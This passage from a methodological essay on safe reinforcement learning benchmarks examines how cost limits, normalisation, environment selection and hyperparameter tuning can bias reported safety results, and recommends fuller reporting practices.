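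If training length is the cause, 0.55 is the fairer figure because it compares two agents trained for the same number of steps. It is also close to the normalised return of 0.54 for PPO-Lagrangian in Ji and colleagues' results on Ant, where their PPO agent scored 5,900. The 0.55 is still approximate, because OmniSafe lists PPO's return as 5,978 ± 886. Using the top or bottom of that range as the reference would change PPO-Lagrangian's score to 0.48 or 0.64.

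The reference return used for normalising can also vary slightly within one paper. In Ji and colleagues' results for CarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian's raw return divided by PPO's is 0.84, but the normalised table lists 0.82. The other safe methods are off by similar proportions, which suggests that the normalised table used a PPO return of about 33.5 instead of the published 32.6. The difference is harmless here, but readers can detect it only because the paper also reports raw scores.

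### The limit decides who passes

Safety Gym's environments come without a cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave the choice to the system's human designer but use 25 in all of their own experiments, and many later papers have kept that number. Using one limit everywhere makes papers easier to compare, but the limit is harder to meet on some tasks than on others. In Ji and colleagues' results, an agent would have to incur about a quarter less cost than PPO to meet the limit on DoggoPush1, and 97% less on DoggoCircle1.

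Lagrangian methods are especially sensitive to the limit, because their cost hovers around it. The following counts come from applying other limits to the costs that Ji and colleagues published for the 20 navigation tasks:

| Limit | Tasks passed by CPO | Tasks passed by TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6 |
| 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 35 | 12 | 15 |

CPO is ahead by one task at the strictest limit, the two methods tie at 25, and TRPO-Lagrangian is clearly ahead at 35. Both methods trained with a limit of 25, so these results don't predict how they would perform if trained with the other limits. Many of the verdicts depend on small differences in cost. Seven of TRPO-Lagrangian's twelve failures, for example, had costs between 26 and 35.

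Cost limits in the offline literature have changed. For DSRL, Liu and colleagues used limits of 20, 40 and 80 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the others, and averaged each method's normalised scores over the three limits. The November 2026 paper *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL and uses one limit per suite: 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. It takes these limits from the work that introduced FISOR, one of the methods it compares with FOCAL.

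Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates all the recorded episodes, gives the clearest view of the effect. It ignores the cost limit, so its raw cost C should be about the same whichever limit applies. Averaging over DSRL's three limits for Safety-Gymnasium gives

(C/20 + C/40 + C/80) / 3 ≈ C/34.3,

so behaviour cloning passes with any cost up to about 34. For the other suites the figure is about 17. Both are more than three times the newer limits.

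Behaviour cloning passed on seven of DSRL's 38 tasks. On two of these, CarGoal1 and CarRun, its average normalised cost was 0.33, which implies raw costs of about 11.3 and 5.7 respectively. Those costs would fail under the newer limits of 10 and 5, as would the implied costs on the other five tasks.

The FOCAL paper's own runs are consistent with this. Behaviour cloning fails on all 26 tasks, with normalised costs of 1.54 on CarGoal1 and 1.88 on CarRun. These correspond to raw costs of 15.4 and 9.4, which would have passed under DSRL's original scheme.

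The effect is harder to isolate for methods that adjust to the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer is a sequence model that receives a target return and a target cost. Of the 17 robot tasks that both papers cover, it passed ten under the original limits and six under the newer ones. But these results come from separate training runs, and on one task, BallRun, it failed under the looser limits and passed under the stricter one.

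The normalised costs in the DSRL and FOCAL tables can't be compared directly, even though both papers report C/d, because they use different cost limits d. On CarGoal1, behaviour cloning has a normalised cost of 0.33 in DSRL's table and FOCAL has 0.80 in its own. FOCAL's normalised cost is more than twice as high, yet its raw cost is lower, at 8.0 compared with about 11.3 for behaviour cloning.

There is a good case for the stricter limits, because a limit that an unconstrained agent already meets can't test whether a safe method works. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO, which ignores safety, has a cost of 48 on PointGoal1 and 59 on CarGoal1, so it would pass on both tasks at DSRL's loosest limit of 80.

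Stricter limits also favour certain methods. FOCAL's training objective contains no cost limit. Instead, the method estimates which states still allow the agent to avoid all future violations, and tries to keep the agent in them. FISOR takes a similar approach, and these two are the only methods in the comparison that pass on every task. With a limit of 40, methods that can use the larger allowance might earn more return while staying within it. Which limit is more relevant depends on the harm that each unit of cost represents. Even 5 per episode is generous if each unit is a collision, whereas 40 could be reasonable for minor wear. The tasks are simulated, so there is no real harm on which to base the limit, and the best evidence is a result that holds over a range of plausible limits.

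### What to publish

Normalisation is still worth doing. Normalised cost makes it easy to see which policies pass and by what margin, and dividing return by that of a well-trained unconstrained agent shows roughly how much return is given up for safety. Some form of normalisation is also needed to average over tasks whose returns differ by a factor of thousands. The problems arise mainly when only the normalised scores are available, because readers often can't recover the raw values from them. A normalised violation of zero could mean a cost of 0 or 25, and an average over three limits doesn't show whether a method failed at the strictest one.

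A paper can avoid this by publishing a few more numbers for each environment:

- **Raw scores:** the mean return and mean cost of every method, along with the cost rate if the agent learned by acting in the environment.
- **Reference scores:** the return, cost and cost rate of the reference agent, or the lowest and highest returns for DSRL's formula.
- **Origin of the reference:** the algorithm, code library and version, number of training steps and number of seeds, and whether the researchers trained the agent themselves or copied its scores from another paper.
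- **Cost limit:** the limit in training and the limit in evaluation, if they differ, with the reason for choosing them. If there are several limits, the results for each one should appear separately.

Researchers should include the unconstrained agent's raw cost in the table even when no formula uses it, because it shows whether the limit was hard to meet. They should also set the limit before they see the results. With the counts above, someone choosing between limits of 20 and 35 afterwards could have declared either CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian the safer method.

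## Choosing environments and accounting for the ones left out

Once scores share a common scale, researchers average them over a slate of environments, and they choose the slate themselves. Few run a whole suite. Leaving environments out changes a method's average even though the method behaves exactly as before. Suppose a method averages A over n environments and B over k of them. Without those k, its average becomes

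A + (k / (n − k)) × (A − B).

Leaving out a third of the environments shifts a method's average result by half the gap between its average on all the environments and its average on the omitted ones. If the method did worse than usual on the omitted environments, leaving them out makes its average look better.

### Safety Gym without its hardest robot

Ray and colleagues averaged their 2019 results over seven sets of environments: all 18 with constraints, the nine at each level of difficulty, the six for each robot, and a set of six called SG6. A reader can use these averages to work out how leaving out one robot changes the overall result. Doggo is the obvious robot to leave out because it has twelve controls, three per leg, compared with two for Point, and must learn to walk before it can attempt any task.

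The scores below are relative to PPO. The row without Doggo is calculated from the published averages for Point and Car.

| Slate | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 environments | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.78 | 0.593 |
| Doggo only (6) | 0.00 | 0.021 | 0.55 | 1.065 |
| Without Doggo (12) | 0.36 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 0.357 |
| SG6 | 0.38 | 0.056 | 1.02 | 0.573 |

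Leaving out the six Doggo environments raises PPO-Lagrangian's average return from 0.24 to 0.36, because it scored 0.0 in them. CPO's results also improve, on both return and excess cost. CPO removed about 41% of PPO's excess cost on average over all 18 environments, and about 64% over the remaining 12. The average is lower with Doggo included because CPO exceeded the cost limit there by slightly more than PPO did.

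Omitting Doggo doesn't make every method look safer. PPO-Lagrangian's violation rises slightly, and its cost rate rises from 0.245 to 0.258. Doggo had lowered these averages, probably because a robot that achieves nothing also stays out of most hazards.

The figures come from 2019 code with three seeds per environment, so they are weak evidence of what the algorithms can do now. Liu and colleagues reworked several of the algorithms, including CPO, and report safer results on most tasks. The arithmetic still applies to any results table.

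Dropping Doggo would also hide one of the benchmark's main findings. PPO and TRPO both learned to control the robot and earned high returns, but the constrained methods struggled to learn to walk safely. Ray and colleagues called for more research on the problem.

The choice of environments can change which method ranks higher. Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (0.331 against 0.240) but a worse cost rate (0.265 against 0.245), so Ray and colleagues' rule does not rank one above the other. On SG6, TRPO-Lagrangian still has the higher return, and its cost rate is slightly lower (0.322 against 0.323), so it dominates PPO-Lagrangian. That ranking depends on a cost-rate difference of 0.001, which is meaningless with three seeds, but the rule as written sets no minimum difference.

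### Official short slates

Ray and colleagues offer SG6, a set of six environments, to researchers who lack the compute to run all 18. Training once in every environment takes 720 million steps per seed, and Doggo accounts for 600 million of them because it trains for ten times as long as the other robots. SG6 takes 150 million. It consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, so every robot, task and difficulty level appears at least once.

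The mix of robots and levels in SG6 is very different from that of the full slate. Doggo falls from a third of the environments to a sixth, and the harder level from half to a sixth, while Point rises from a third to two thirds. All three constrained methods have higher returns on SG6 than on the full slate. CPO's return of 1.02 on SG6 suggests that it loses no return compared with PPO, but over all 18 environments it loses about a fifth. Violations change less predictably, with PPO-Lagrangian's score doubling and CPO's falling slightly. SG6 works for comparing methods that have all run on it, but an SG6 score is a poor estimate of a score on the full slate.

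DSRL has a short results table rather than a short experiment. Liu and colleagues ran seven offline methods on all 38 datasets, put 23 "representative" ones in the main text, and left the complete results to the supplement. They don't explain how they chose the 23. Some average normalised costs differ a lot between the two tables:

| Method and suite | Main table | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.60 | 0.75 |
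| BC-Safe, MetaDrive | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag, MetaDrive | 1.01 | 2.05 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, Safety-Gymnasium | 1.01 | 1.06 |

On the three MetaDrive driving tasks shown in the main table, BCQ-Lag's average cost is just over the limit, but over all nine it is twice the limit. The selection has the opposite effect on BC-Safe, which fails on average over the three tasks and passes comfortably over all nine. Its cost on one task was 3.25 times the limit, and that task makes up a third of the three-task average but only a ninth of the full one. Of the 21 averages in the table (seven methods on three suites), this is the only one that moves from one side of the limit to the other when all tasks are included.

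The main table leaves out a disproportionate share of the hardest tasks. All seven methods exceeded the limit on four of the 38 tasks, and three of those four appear only in the supplement. Two of those three are Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Car robot drives in circles while staying inside a boundary. The main table includes a nearly identical task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which three methods pass. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps. Someone who reads only the main table could easily conclude that offline methods can handle this kind of task.

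There is little sign that they chose the subset to flatter a method. The Constrained Decision Transformer, their own earlier work, fails on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks by either average. If the main table had left out only the four circling tasks, the method's normalised cost would have fallen from 1.06 to 0.95, a pass. But the table also omits two speed-limit tasks on which the method did well, which keeps its average just above 1.

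Publishing the full table also lets readers check the text. Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe keeps "costs below the threshold of 1 across all tasks", but in their complete results its cost is above 1 on seven of them.

### What recent papers cover

A benchmark's name gives readers little information about which of its tasks a paper used. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports results "on the DSRL benchmark" in its abstract and on "multiple DSRL benchmark tasks" in its introduction. Either phrase could describe the 38 tasks used in *DexDICE* or the 26 used in the paper that introduces FOCAL.

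*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called JointSAC on eleven environments and reported results for all of them. JointSAC's mean cost never exceeded 0.03 while an adversary pushed the robots. Three of the environments are standard balancing and walking tasks. The other eight are speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, but they cover only four robots, with two versions of the task for each, so the environments are less varied than their number suggests.

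Rao and colleagues include no navigation tasks in their evaluation and give no reason. One possible reason is a limitation they list, that JointSAC needs full knowledge of the state and a continuous measure of how close the agent is to danger. The cost signal in a navigation task normally records only whether the robot touched something. The omission matters because the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested were tail-safe only on speed-limit tasks. JointSAC's near-zero costs are good evidence about speed limits but almost no evidence about avoiding obstacles.

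*SB-TRPO* uses a more varied set of tasks. It runs the navigation tasks only at level 2, which has the most hazards, even though this works against its own method. The description of the experiments lists two robots and four navigation tasks, or eight pairs, plus two speed-limit tasks. The main results table omits two of the eight pairs, Point on the circling task and Car on the button task, without explanation. Some secondary experiments cover even fewer tasks. For example, a test of whether rival methods do better with a looser cost limit uses four.

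The method's apparent safety depends heavily on which tasks are included. The share of episodes with no violation averages 79% over the eight tasks. It averages 67% over the five tasks with scattered hazards and 99% over the circling task and the two speed-limit tasks. Dropping only the button task, where the share was 47%, would raise the overall average to 84%.

*SB-TRPO* also points out that some researchers modify the environments, for instance by giving the agent more informative observations. This kind of selection is less visible because the task keeps its name, but the scores are no longer comparable with those of other researchers.

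A paper can also leave out different tasks for different methods. Tetteh and Fleming's main results include CPO on one task and TRPO-Lagrangian on three. Averaging the costs by method gives 19 for CPO and 71 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but on the one task with results for both, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is 47.

### Which reasons for exclusion hold up

Limited compute is a good reason to leave out environments, provided the researcher chooses them before seeing any results. Doggo takes five sixths of Safety Gym's training steps, so it would be unreasonable to expect everyone to run the full set. SG6 reduces the compute needed but keeps one Doggo environment, so its results can still show problems with that robot. Dropping all six Doggo environments would save more compute, but it would also remove the robot on which the constrained methods did worst.

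An infeasible limit is also a good reason to leave out an environment, because no policy can meet it. But the researcher needs to show that the limit is infeasible, and the failure of every method tested is weak evidence. On most navigation tasks, a robot that stays put will meet a limit of 25, so that limit is feasible even if nobody has found a way to meet it while doing the task. A limit of zero is more doubtful. The button tasks contain moving objects that could hit a stationary robot, and the lowest mean cost *SB-TRPO* reports for any method on Point's button task is 5.8. A reasonable check is to train an agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. If even that agent exceeds the limit, the researcher has a case for changing the limit or setting the environment aside.

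Whether it is reasonable to exclude an environment where every method fails depends on the claim. Such an environment doesn't help show which method passes more often. But if the claim is that a method is safe across a suite, the failure counts against that method even though the others failed too.

Rao and colleagues faced a similar choice when they set the strength of the adversary's pushes. They report that anything stronger led to high violations for all algorithms, including their own. Stopping there is sensible for a comparison, and they disclose it. It also means the near-zero costs hold only up to a strength they chose partly because JointSAC could withstand it. Results at one or two higher settings would have shown how quickly violations increase.

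If only the authors' method fails in an environment, they have no good reason to leave that environment out of its score, but they can narrow their claim. If the method needs a continuous measure of danger, they can reasonably claim that it works only where one exists, as long as they define that scope by a property of the environment and include every environment that has the property. For example, they can claim that the method is safe on speed-limit tasks, but not that it is safe on Safety-Gymnasium if they omitted the navigation tasks without saying so.

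Choosing environments after seeing the results is the worst case, because noise alone can then make an unsafe method pass. Suppose a method's true cost is 27 in each of ten environments, the limit is 25, and measured costs scatter around 27 with a standard deviation of 8. The average over all ten will typically be about 27, which fails. If the researcher drops the three environments with the highest measured costs, the expected average of the other seven is about 23, which passes. This can happen without bad faith, because a researcher who checks only high-cost environments for bugs will tend to find reasons to drop them.

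### The argument that unsolved environments only add noise

Some researchers might still prefer to drop environments that no method has solved. If every agent fails, the differences between them could be due to chance, and including those environments would make the average less precise and obscure real differences in other environments. This is sometimes true of returns normalised by a weak reference score, as on PointPush1.

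However, Doggo shifts the averages in a consistent direction, which random noise would not do. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.0 is an average over six environments with three seeds each, so bad luck in a run or two can't explain it. The methods also failed in different ways, which matters to anyone choosing between a dangerous robot and one that can't do its task. CPO earned about half of PPO's return on Doggo and exceeded the cost limit by more than PPO did, while the two Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but earned almost no return.

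Under a strict limit, the rule would also discard most of the evidence. On seven of the eight tasks in *SB-TRPO*, no method met the limit of zero, so the rule would keep only the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot has a speed limit. Yet the failures on the other seven tasks vary widely in size. On Point's level-2 goal task, for example, mean costs range from 7.3 to 110.

If the concern is noise, researchers can run more seeds to reduce it and use a better reference score so that normalisation doesn't magnify it. They can also report the unsolved environments as a separate group. Each of these options keeps a record of the failures, which readers need in order to tell when a later method solves those environments.

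### Reporting exclusions

The safest choice of slate is one that somebody else has already defined, such as a full suite or SG6. Researchers who need their own should cover the suite's robots, tasks and difficulty levels in roughly their original proportions, and publish the list before the main runs begin, for example in a dated commit to a public code repository. They can then follow three rules:

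1. List every environment tried, including those from pilot runs and those whose training crashed. For each one left out, state the reason and whether the decision came before or after seeing results.
2. Run every method on the same environments. If a method has gaps, compare it with the others only where they overlap.
3. Report the average with and without each exclusion. For PPO-Lagrangian, this would be "0.24 over all 18 environments, 0.36 without Doggo".

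The third rule matters most because it lets readers who disagree with an exclusion undo it. It also takes little work to follow when the runs already exist, as they did for DSRL.

If an excluded environment has no results, readers can still work out how bad they would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose a method's normalised cost averages A over the n − k environments reported, and k are missing. The average over all n stays within the limit only if the missing ones average at most

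(n − (n − k) × A) / k.

If a method's cost averages 0.8 times the limit over eight of ten environments, the other two could average up to 1.8 times the limit without pushing the overall average above it. DSRL's main table gives BC-Safe an average of 0.60 over 15 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so the other six would have to average more than 2.0 to push its overall average over the limit. According to the supplement, they averaged about 1.1, so the overall average stayed below the limit, although BC-Safe's cost on one of the six was 3.38 times the limit.

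## Tuning the compared methods fairly

After choosing the environments, a researcher has to choose each method's hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rates and penalty sizes that stay fixed during a training run. A row labelled "PPO-Lagrangian" in a results table describes that method with one set of hyperparameters, and a different set might have put it on the other side of the cost limit.

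### The settings that matter most for safety

In Lagrangian methods, the ordinary rule updates the penalty λ, also called the multiplier, from the latest measured cost C and the limit d:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The researcher chooses the starting value of λ and its learning rate η. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of the library's documentation, warns that the agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may otherwise violate the constraint. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's cost stays at 50 until λ reaches 1. Starting from zero, λ reaches 1 in two updates if η is 0.035, but takes 400 updates if η is 0.0001. With the larger rate, λ also overshoots to 1.75, which may make the agent too cautious until λ comes down.

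In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the Lagrange multiplier λ matters on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained PPO-Lagrangian with λ fixed at each of 25 values, starting at zero (plain PPO). They used ten seeds and trained each run for 10 million steps. They plotted return and cost over the last 5% of training against λ.

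The best λ, at which the cost just meets the limit, differed for each task, and return dropped when λ was higher. A value tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to another. Differences in scale may be part of the reason. If a task's rewards double, λ must also double to keep the same balance between reward and cost, and Spoor and colleagues did not correct for this.

Updating λ automatically worked well in the same study. Starting from λ = 0.001 with η = 0.035, the ordinary update rule matched the best fixed λ on the circling and goal tasks and earned more return on the other two. But the researcher still has to choose η, and the study used only one value.

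PID updates were meant to make λ steadier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set λ from three quantities: the current excess cost, the accumulated excess, and how fast cost is rising. Each has its own multiplying factor, called a gain. The ordinary rule uses only the accumulated excess. Stooke and colleagues reported better performance and less sensitivity to settings, but later results are mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared the two rules with six seeds per task:

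| Task | Ordinary rule: best return | Ordinary rule: time over limit | PID: best return | PID: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | never met the limit | never met the limit |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

"Time over limit" is the share of training steps with a violation after the agent first met the limit. PID was much safer on two tasks, slightly worse on one, and failed on the goal task. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, 0.0001 for both the current and the accumulated excess and zero for the rate of change. By the formulas in the paper, the gain on accumulated excess is 350 times smaller than the ordinary rule's η. With an excess of 25, λ would again need about 400 updates to reach 1. This slowness could explain the failure on the goal task. If it does,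 the table reflects badly chosen gains more than a weakness of PID control.

Other papers also suggest that the gains matter. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a rival method for tasks with several constraints, tried PID gains similar to those in Stooke and colleagues' tests. Only a narrow range of gains, such as 0.001 on accumulated excess, kept the cost fairly steady around the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". In Ji and colleagues' results, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on nine of the 20 navigation tasks, and the ordinary version did on 14.

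This makes it hard to interpret a new method's lead over a PID baseline. For example, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* attributes the violations of ordinary and PID multipliers partly to their sensitivity to parameters, and reports that its own method reduces violations by up to 74%. Tuning the older methods better would probably shrink such a lead.

The cost critic, a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from a given situation, can also cause problems. The policy update uses its estimates to determine which actions to discourage. If the critic learns too slowly, the update may discourage the wrong actions, and a larger λ only amplifies the mistake. The critic's discount factor also matters because it sets how much future cost counts. At the common value of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and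 a cost 500 steps ahead, half the length of a typical episode, counts for less than 1%. There is less evidence about the critic than about λ because Spoor and colleagues kept the critic's settings fixed.

### The same method in different code

Two researchers can run "CPO" and get very different results because they use different code. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with older implementations on ten tasks, with three seeds and a limit of 25. The older code included OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, the independent library RL-Safety-Algorithms, and the original code for FOCOPS. On CarButton1, the results were:

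| Method and code | Return (PPO = 1) | Cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, SafePO | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| CPO, Safety Starter Agents | 0.34 | 3.65 |
| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | −0.06 | 3.30 |
| FOCOPS, SafePO | 0.04 | 1.21 |
| FOCOPS, original code | 0.53 | 6.02 |

With SafePO's code, FOCOPS exceeds the limit by about a fifth and hardly does the task. With the original code, it gets half of PPO's return but reaches six times the limit. A new method could beat the SafePO version on return and the original version on safety, so the choice of code partly determines which advantage its inventors can claim.

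All five results on CarButton1 violate the cost limit, but on other tasks, whether a method meets the limit depends on the implementation. On the Walker2d speed-limit task, CPO's normalised cost is 0.81, 1.85 or 0.67, depending on the implementation used. The table below shows how many of the ten tasks each implementation passes.

| Code | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 6 | 5 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 3 | 7 |
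| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 5 | 8 |

CPO is slightly ahead in SafePO and clearly behind in the other two. On eight of the ten tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian meets the limit in some of the three versions but not in others.

Code libraries differ in default settings and implementation, and with three seeds some of the differences in their results will be luck. Whatever the cause, an algorithm's name is not enough to identify a baseline. Researchers should report the library, its version and every setting, and run all methods in one library where possible. When a result depends on a baseline being unsafe, they should check it with a second implementation of that baseline.

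### How picking the best setting inflates a score

Tuning becomes misleading when a researcher chooses settings using the same scores that the paper later reports. The process usually looks like this:

1. Choose k candidate settings for the method.
2. Train the method with each of them on one environment.
3. Measure the return and cost of each result.
4. Keep the setting with the best scores and put those scores in the table.
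5. Repeat for the next environment, where a different setting may win.

The problem is in step 4, because a measured score reflects both the real quality of a setting and the luck of the runs, and the best score tends to come from a lucky run. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a researcher tries five settings that all have a true cost of 27 and measures costs of 31, 24, 28, 22 and 30. The researcher reports 22, which is within the limit, but a new run with the same setting would probably have a cost of about 27 and fail.

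The bias grows with the number of settings. If measured costs scatter around 27 with a standard deviation of 4 and follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

| Settings tried | Expected lowest cost | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 24.7 | 52% |
| 5 | 22.3 | 84% |
| 10 | 20.8 | 98% |
| 20 | 19.5 | Over 99% |

Researchers more often pick the setting with the highest return among those that meet the limit. This doesn't solve the problem, because with ten settings there is still a 98% chance that at least one will pass. If luck in return is unrelated to luck in cost, the reported cost will average about 22.4.

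Averaging over environments doesn't remove the bias either, because choosing a setting separately for each environment shifts every score in the same direction. With ten settings per environment, the average over 20 environments would still be about 20.8. This average would also vary less than any single score, so the false result would look more certain.

Suppose the researcher tunes only the new method and runs its rival once with default settings. If both have a true cost of 27, the reported cost will be about 20.8 for the new method and about 27 for the rival, although they are equally unsafe. In practice some settings really are better than others, so tuning would give the rival a real improvement as well as lucky scores.

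Tuning both methods equally makes the comparison fairer, but the reported value for each would then be about 20.8, and both would wrongly pass. The researcher has to measure the chosen settings again in new runs to find out whether either method meets the limit.

Using a rival method's default settings is reasonable if its inventors tuned them for the same environments and cost limit. Otherwise, the defaults may be a poor fit, as the differences in the best λ between tasks suggest. A simple compromise is to include the defaults among the rival's candidate settings and search the rest as thoroughly as for the new method.

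### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by their measured cost creates the same bias as choosing the best of 50 settings. Choosing checkpoints this way is especially tempting with Lagrangian methods, because their cost swings above and below the limit and some checkpoints are almost sure to fall below it.

The "best return" in Spoor and colleagues' table is a result of this kind, since it counts only moments when the cost was below the limit. On the goal task, the ordinary rule reached a return of 18.8 at such a moment, but after it first met the limit, 47.3% of the steps were violations. A researcher who stopped training at an arbitrary later point would have had a nearly even chance of getting an unsafe policy.

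Spoor and colleagues suggest that selecting the best model for deployment may be a good use of Lagrangian methods, which are designed to approach the limit over time instead of obeying it throughout training. This is reasonable, because checkpoints can differ in real quality and nobody has to deploy the last one. The researcher should then test the chosen checkpoint in new episodes and report only those results. This takes much less computation than retesting a setting, because it needs no further training.

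A claim that an algorithm produces safe policies also has to cover how the checkpoint was selected. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including selection, for each seed, with the same number of checkpoints and test episodes for every method. It is simpler to always evaluate the final checkpoint, as *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) does for its main models.

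### When settings may differ between environments

The best λ depends on a task's rewards and costs, so using the same value everywhere can needlessly handicap a method. Using different settings in different environments is legitimate if they follow from a fixed rule that the researcher declares in advance and applies to every method. The rule then becomes part of the method, and someone else could apply it to a new environment without seeing the test results.

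Kwon and colleagues study agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task using their record of earlier episodes, without changing the network's weights. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that makes actions with high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each episode, up to a cap that differs between environments.

To set the cap, they tried eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 on training tasks and took the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. This gave a cap of 1 for a grid world, 10 for CarGoal and the HalfCheetah robot, and 30 for PointGoal and the Ant robot. They chose the step size, expressed as a multiple of the cap, on the grid world alone and used the same multiple everywhere.

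This is much better than using the test results to choose the cap, because the test tasks are separate and the rule is based on return, not on the costs that the paper uses as evidence of safety. The 75% threshold is still a judgement, and a different threshold could give different caps.

The comparison is less even for the other methods. The main rival, Safe AD, has no equivalent setting to tune. Kwon and colleagues trained the Constrained Decision Transformer with the same settings as their other models instead of tuning it separately. It never learned to find the goal in the grid world, where its return was 0.01, against 0.89 for Safe AD. Better tuning might have helped, so this result is weak evidence against it.

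Holding A-Lag's multiplier at zero shows how much this tuned part contributes. On CarGoal, the mean cost was 14.8 for Safe AD, 14.3 for A-Lag without the multiplier and 11.8 with it, so the multiplier accounts for most of the improvement over Safe AD. On Ant, the multiplier raised A-Lag's mean cost from 3.5 to 4.1, which was still below Safe AD's 5.6.

### Better ways to tune

The first remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget, counted in training runs or environment steps. Allowing the same number of values for each setting would favour complicated methods, because they would get more runs. Five values for one learning rate need five runs, but five values for each of three PID gains need 125 if the researcher tries every combination. With an equal budget, difficulty of tuning counts against a method, which is fair because it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to use the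 method.

Using one setting across all environments also reduces the bias. In the earlier example, suppose the researcher chooses the best of ten settings by their average cost over 20 environments. Averaging cancels most of the luck before the choice is made, so the winning average would be about 25.6 instead of 20.8, closer to the true value of 27. If differences in reward scale make a single setting unworkable, a fixed rule for rescaling rewards is better than choosing λ by hand for each task.

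The most important remedy is to use separate seeds for selection and reporting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson et al., 2023) describes a two-stage experiment that first chooses the settings and then runs the comparison. With ten candidate settings and three seeds each, the first stage takes 30 runs. Training the winner with ten new seeds adds only ten runs to those 30, and the new results keep any real improvement while removing the luck of the selection seeds. The paper also recommends checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the tested range, because a better one may lie beyond it.

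Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, go further by making the search part of the method. They argue that many papers on offline methods quietly use the live environment to choose settings. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, which stays the same for every dataset. Their evaluation then works as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the range, train a policy with each, and record its scores over many episodes. They trained 20 policies per algorithm.
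2. Pick eight of these policies at random and simulate a search for the best one. Each test reveals the score of a single episode, and a standard selection algorithm decides which policy to test next.
3. After each test, take the policy that currently looks best and record its true average score, not the lucky score that got it chosen.
4. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average result against the number of test episodes.

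The plot shows how well a method performs after little tuning and after a lot. No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. In some cases, more testing made the choice of policy worse for a while, because of what Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies. These have mediocre average scores but occasionally outscore the best policies, so they can look good after a few test episodes.

The protocol measures only reward, but researchers could adapt it by choosing the highest-return policy that appears to meet the cost limit, then plotting its true cost. Distractors would be a particular danger. Suppose the limit is 20, and one policy always costs 18 while another has a 90% chance of costing 10 in each episode and a 10% chance of costing 150. The second policy's true mean cost is 24, which exceeds the limit, but it looks safer than the first 90% of the time after one test episode and 35%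 of the time after ten.

### Tuning also causes harm

Outside a simulator, every setting tried and discarded during tuning would have caused real harm. For the goal task, Spoor and colleagues searched over λ using 250 runs of 10 million steps each, or 2.5 million episodes of 1,000 steps in total. Ten of those runs used a λ of zero, which gave safety no weight. If they incurred a cost of about 48 per episode, as PPO did in Ji and colleagues' results, those ten runs alone had a total cost of about 4.8 million.

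The usual cost rate leaves out the cost of tuning because it covers only the runs in the results table. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings with a cost rate of 0.05 each, then trains a final agent with a cost rate of 0.025. The researcher would report 0.025, which just meets a limit of 25. If all 11 runs are equally long, their overall rate is about 0.048, nearly twice as high. Anyone proposing to train in the real world should report the total cost of tuning, including abandoned runs.

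Offline methods avoid harm during training, but testing their candidate policies in the real world can still cause it. Suppose someone tests eight policies for ten episodes each, and four of them cost 20 per episode while the other four cost 100. The tests incur a total cost of 4,800, the same as 192 episodes that each reach a cost limit of 25. Adjusting λ after deployment has a similar drawback. A-Lag's multiplier starts at zero in each new deployment and rises, making the agent more careful, only after an episode has exceeded its cost budget.

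## Giving every method the same training budget

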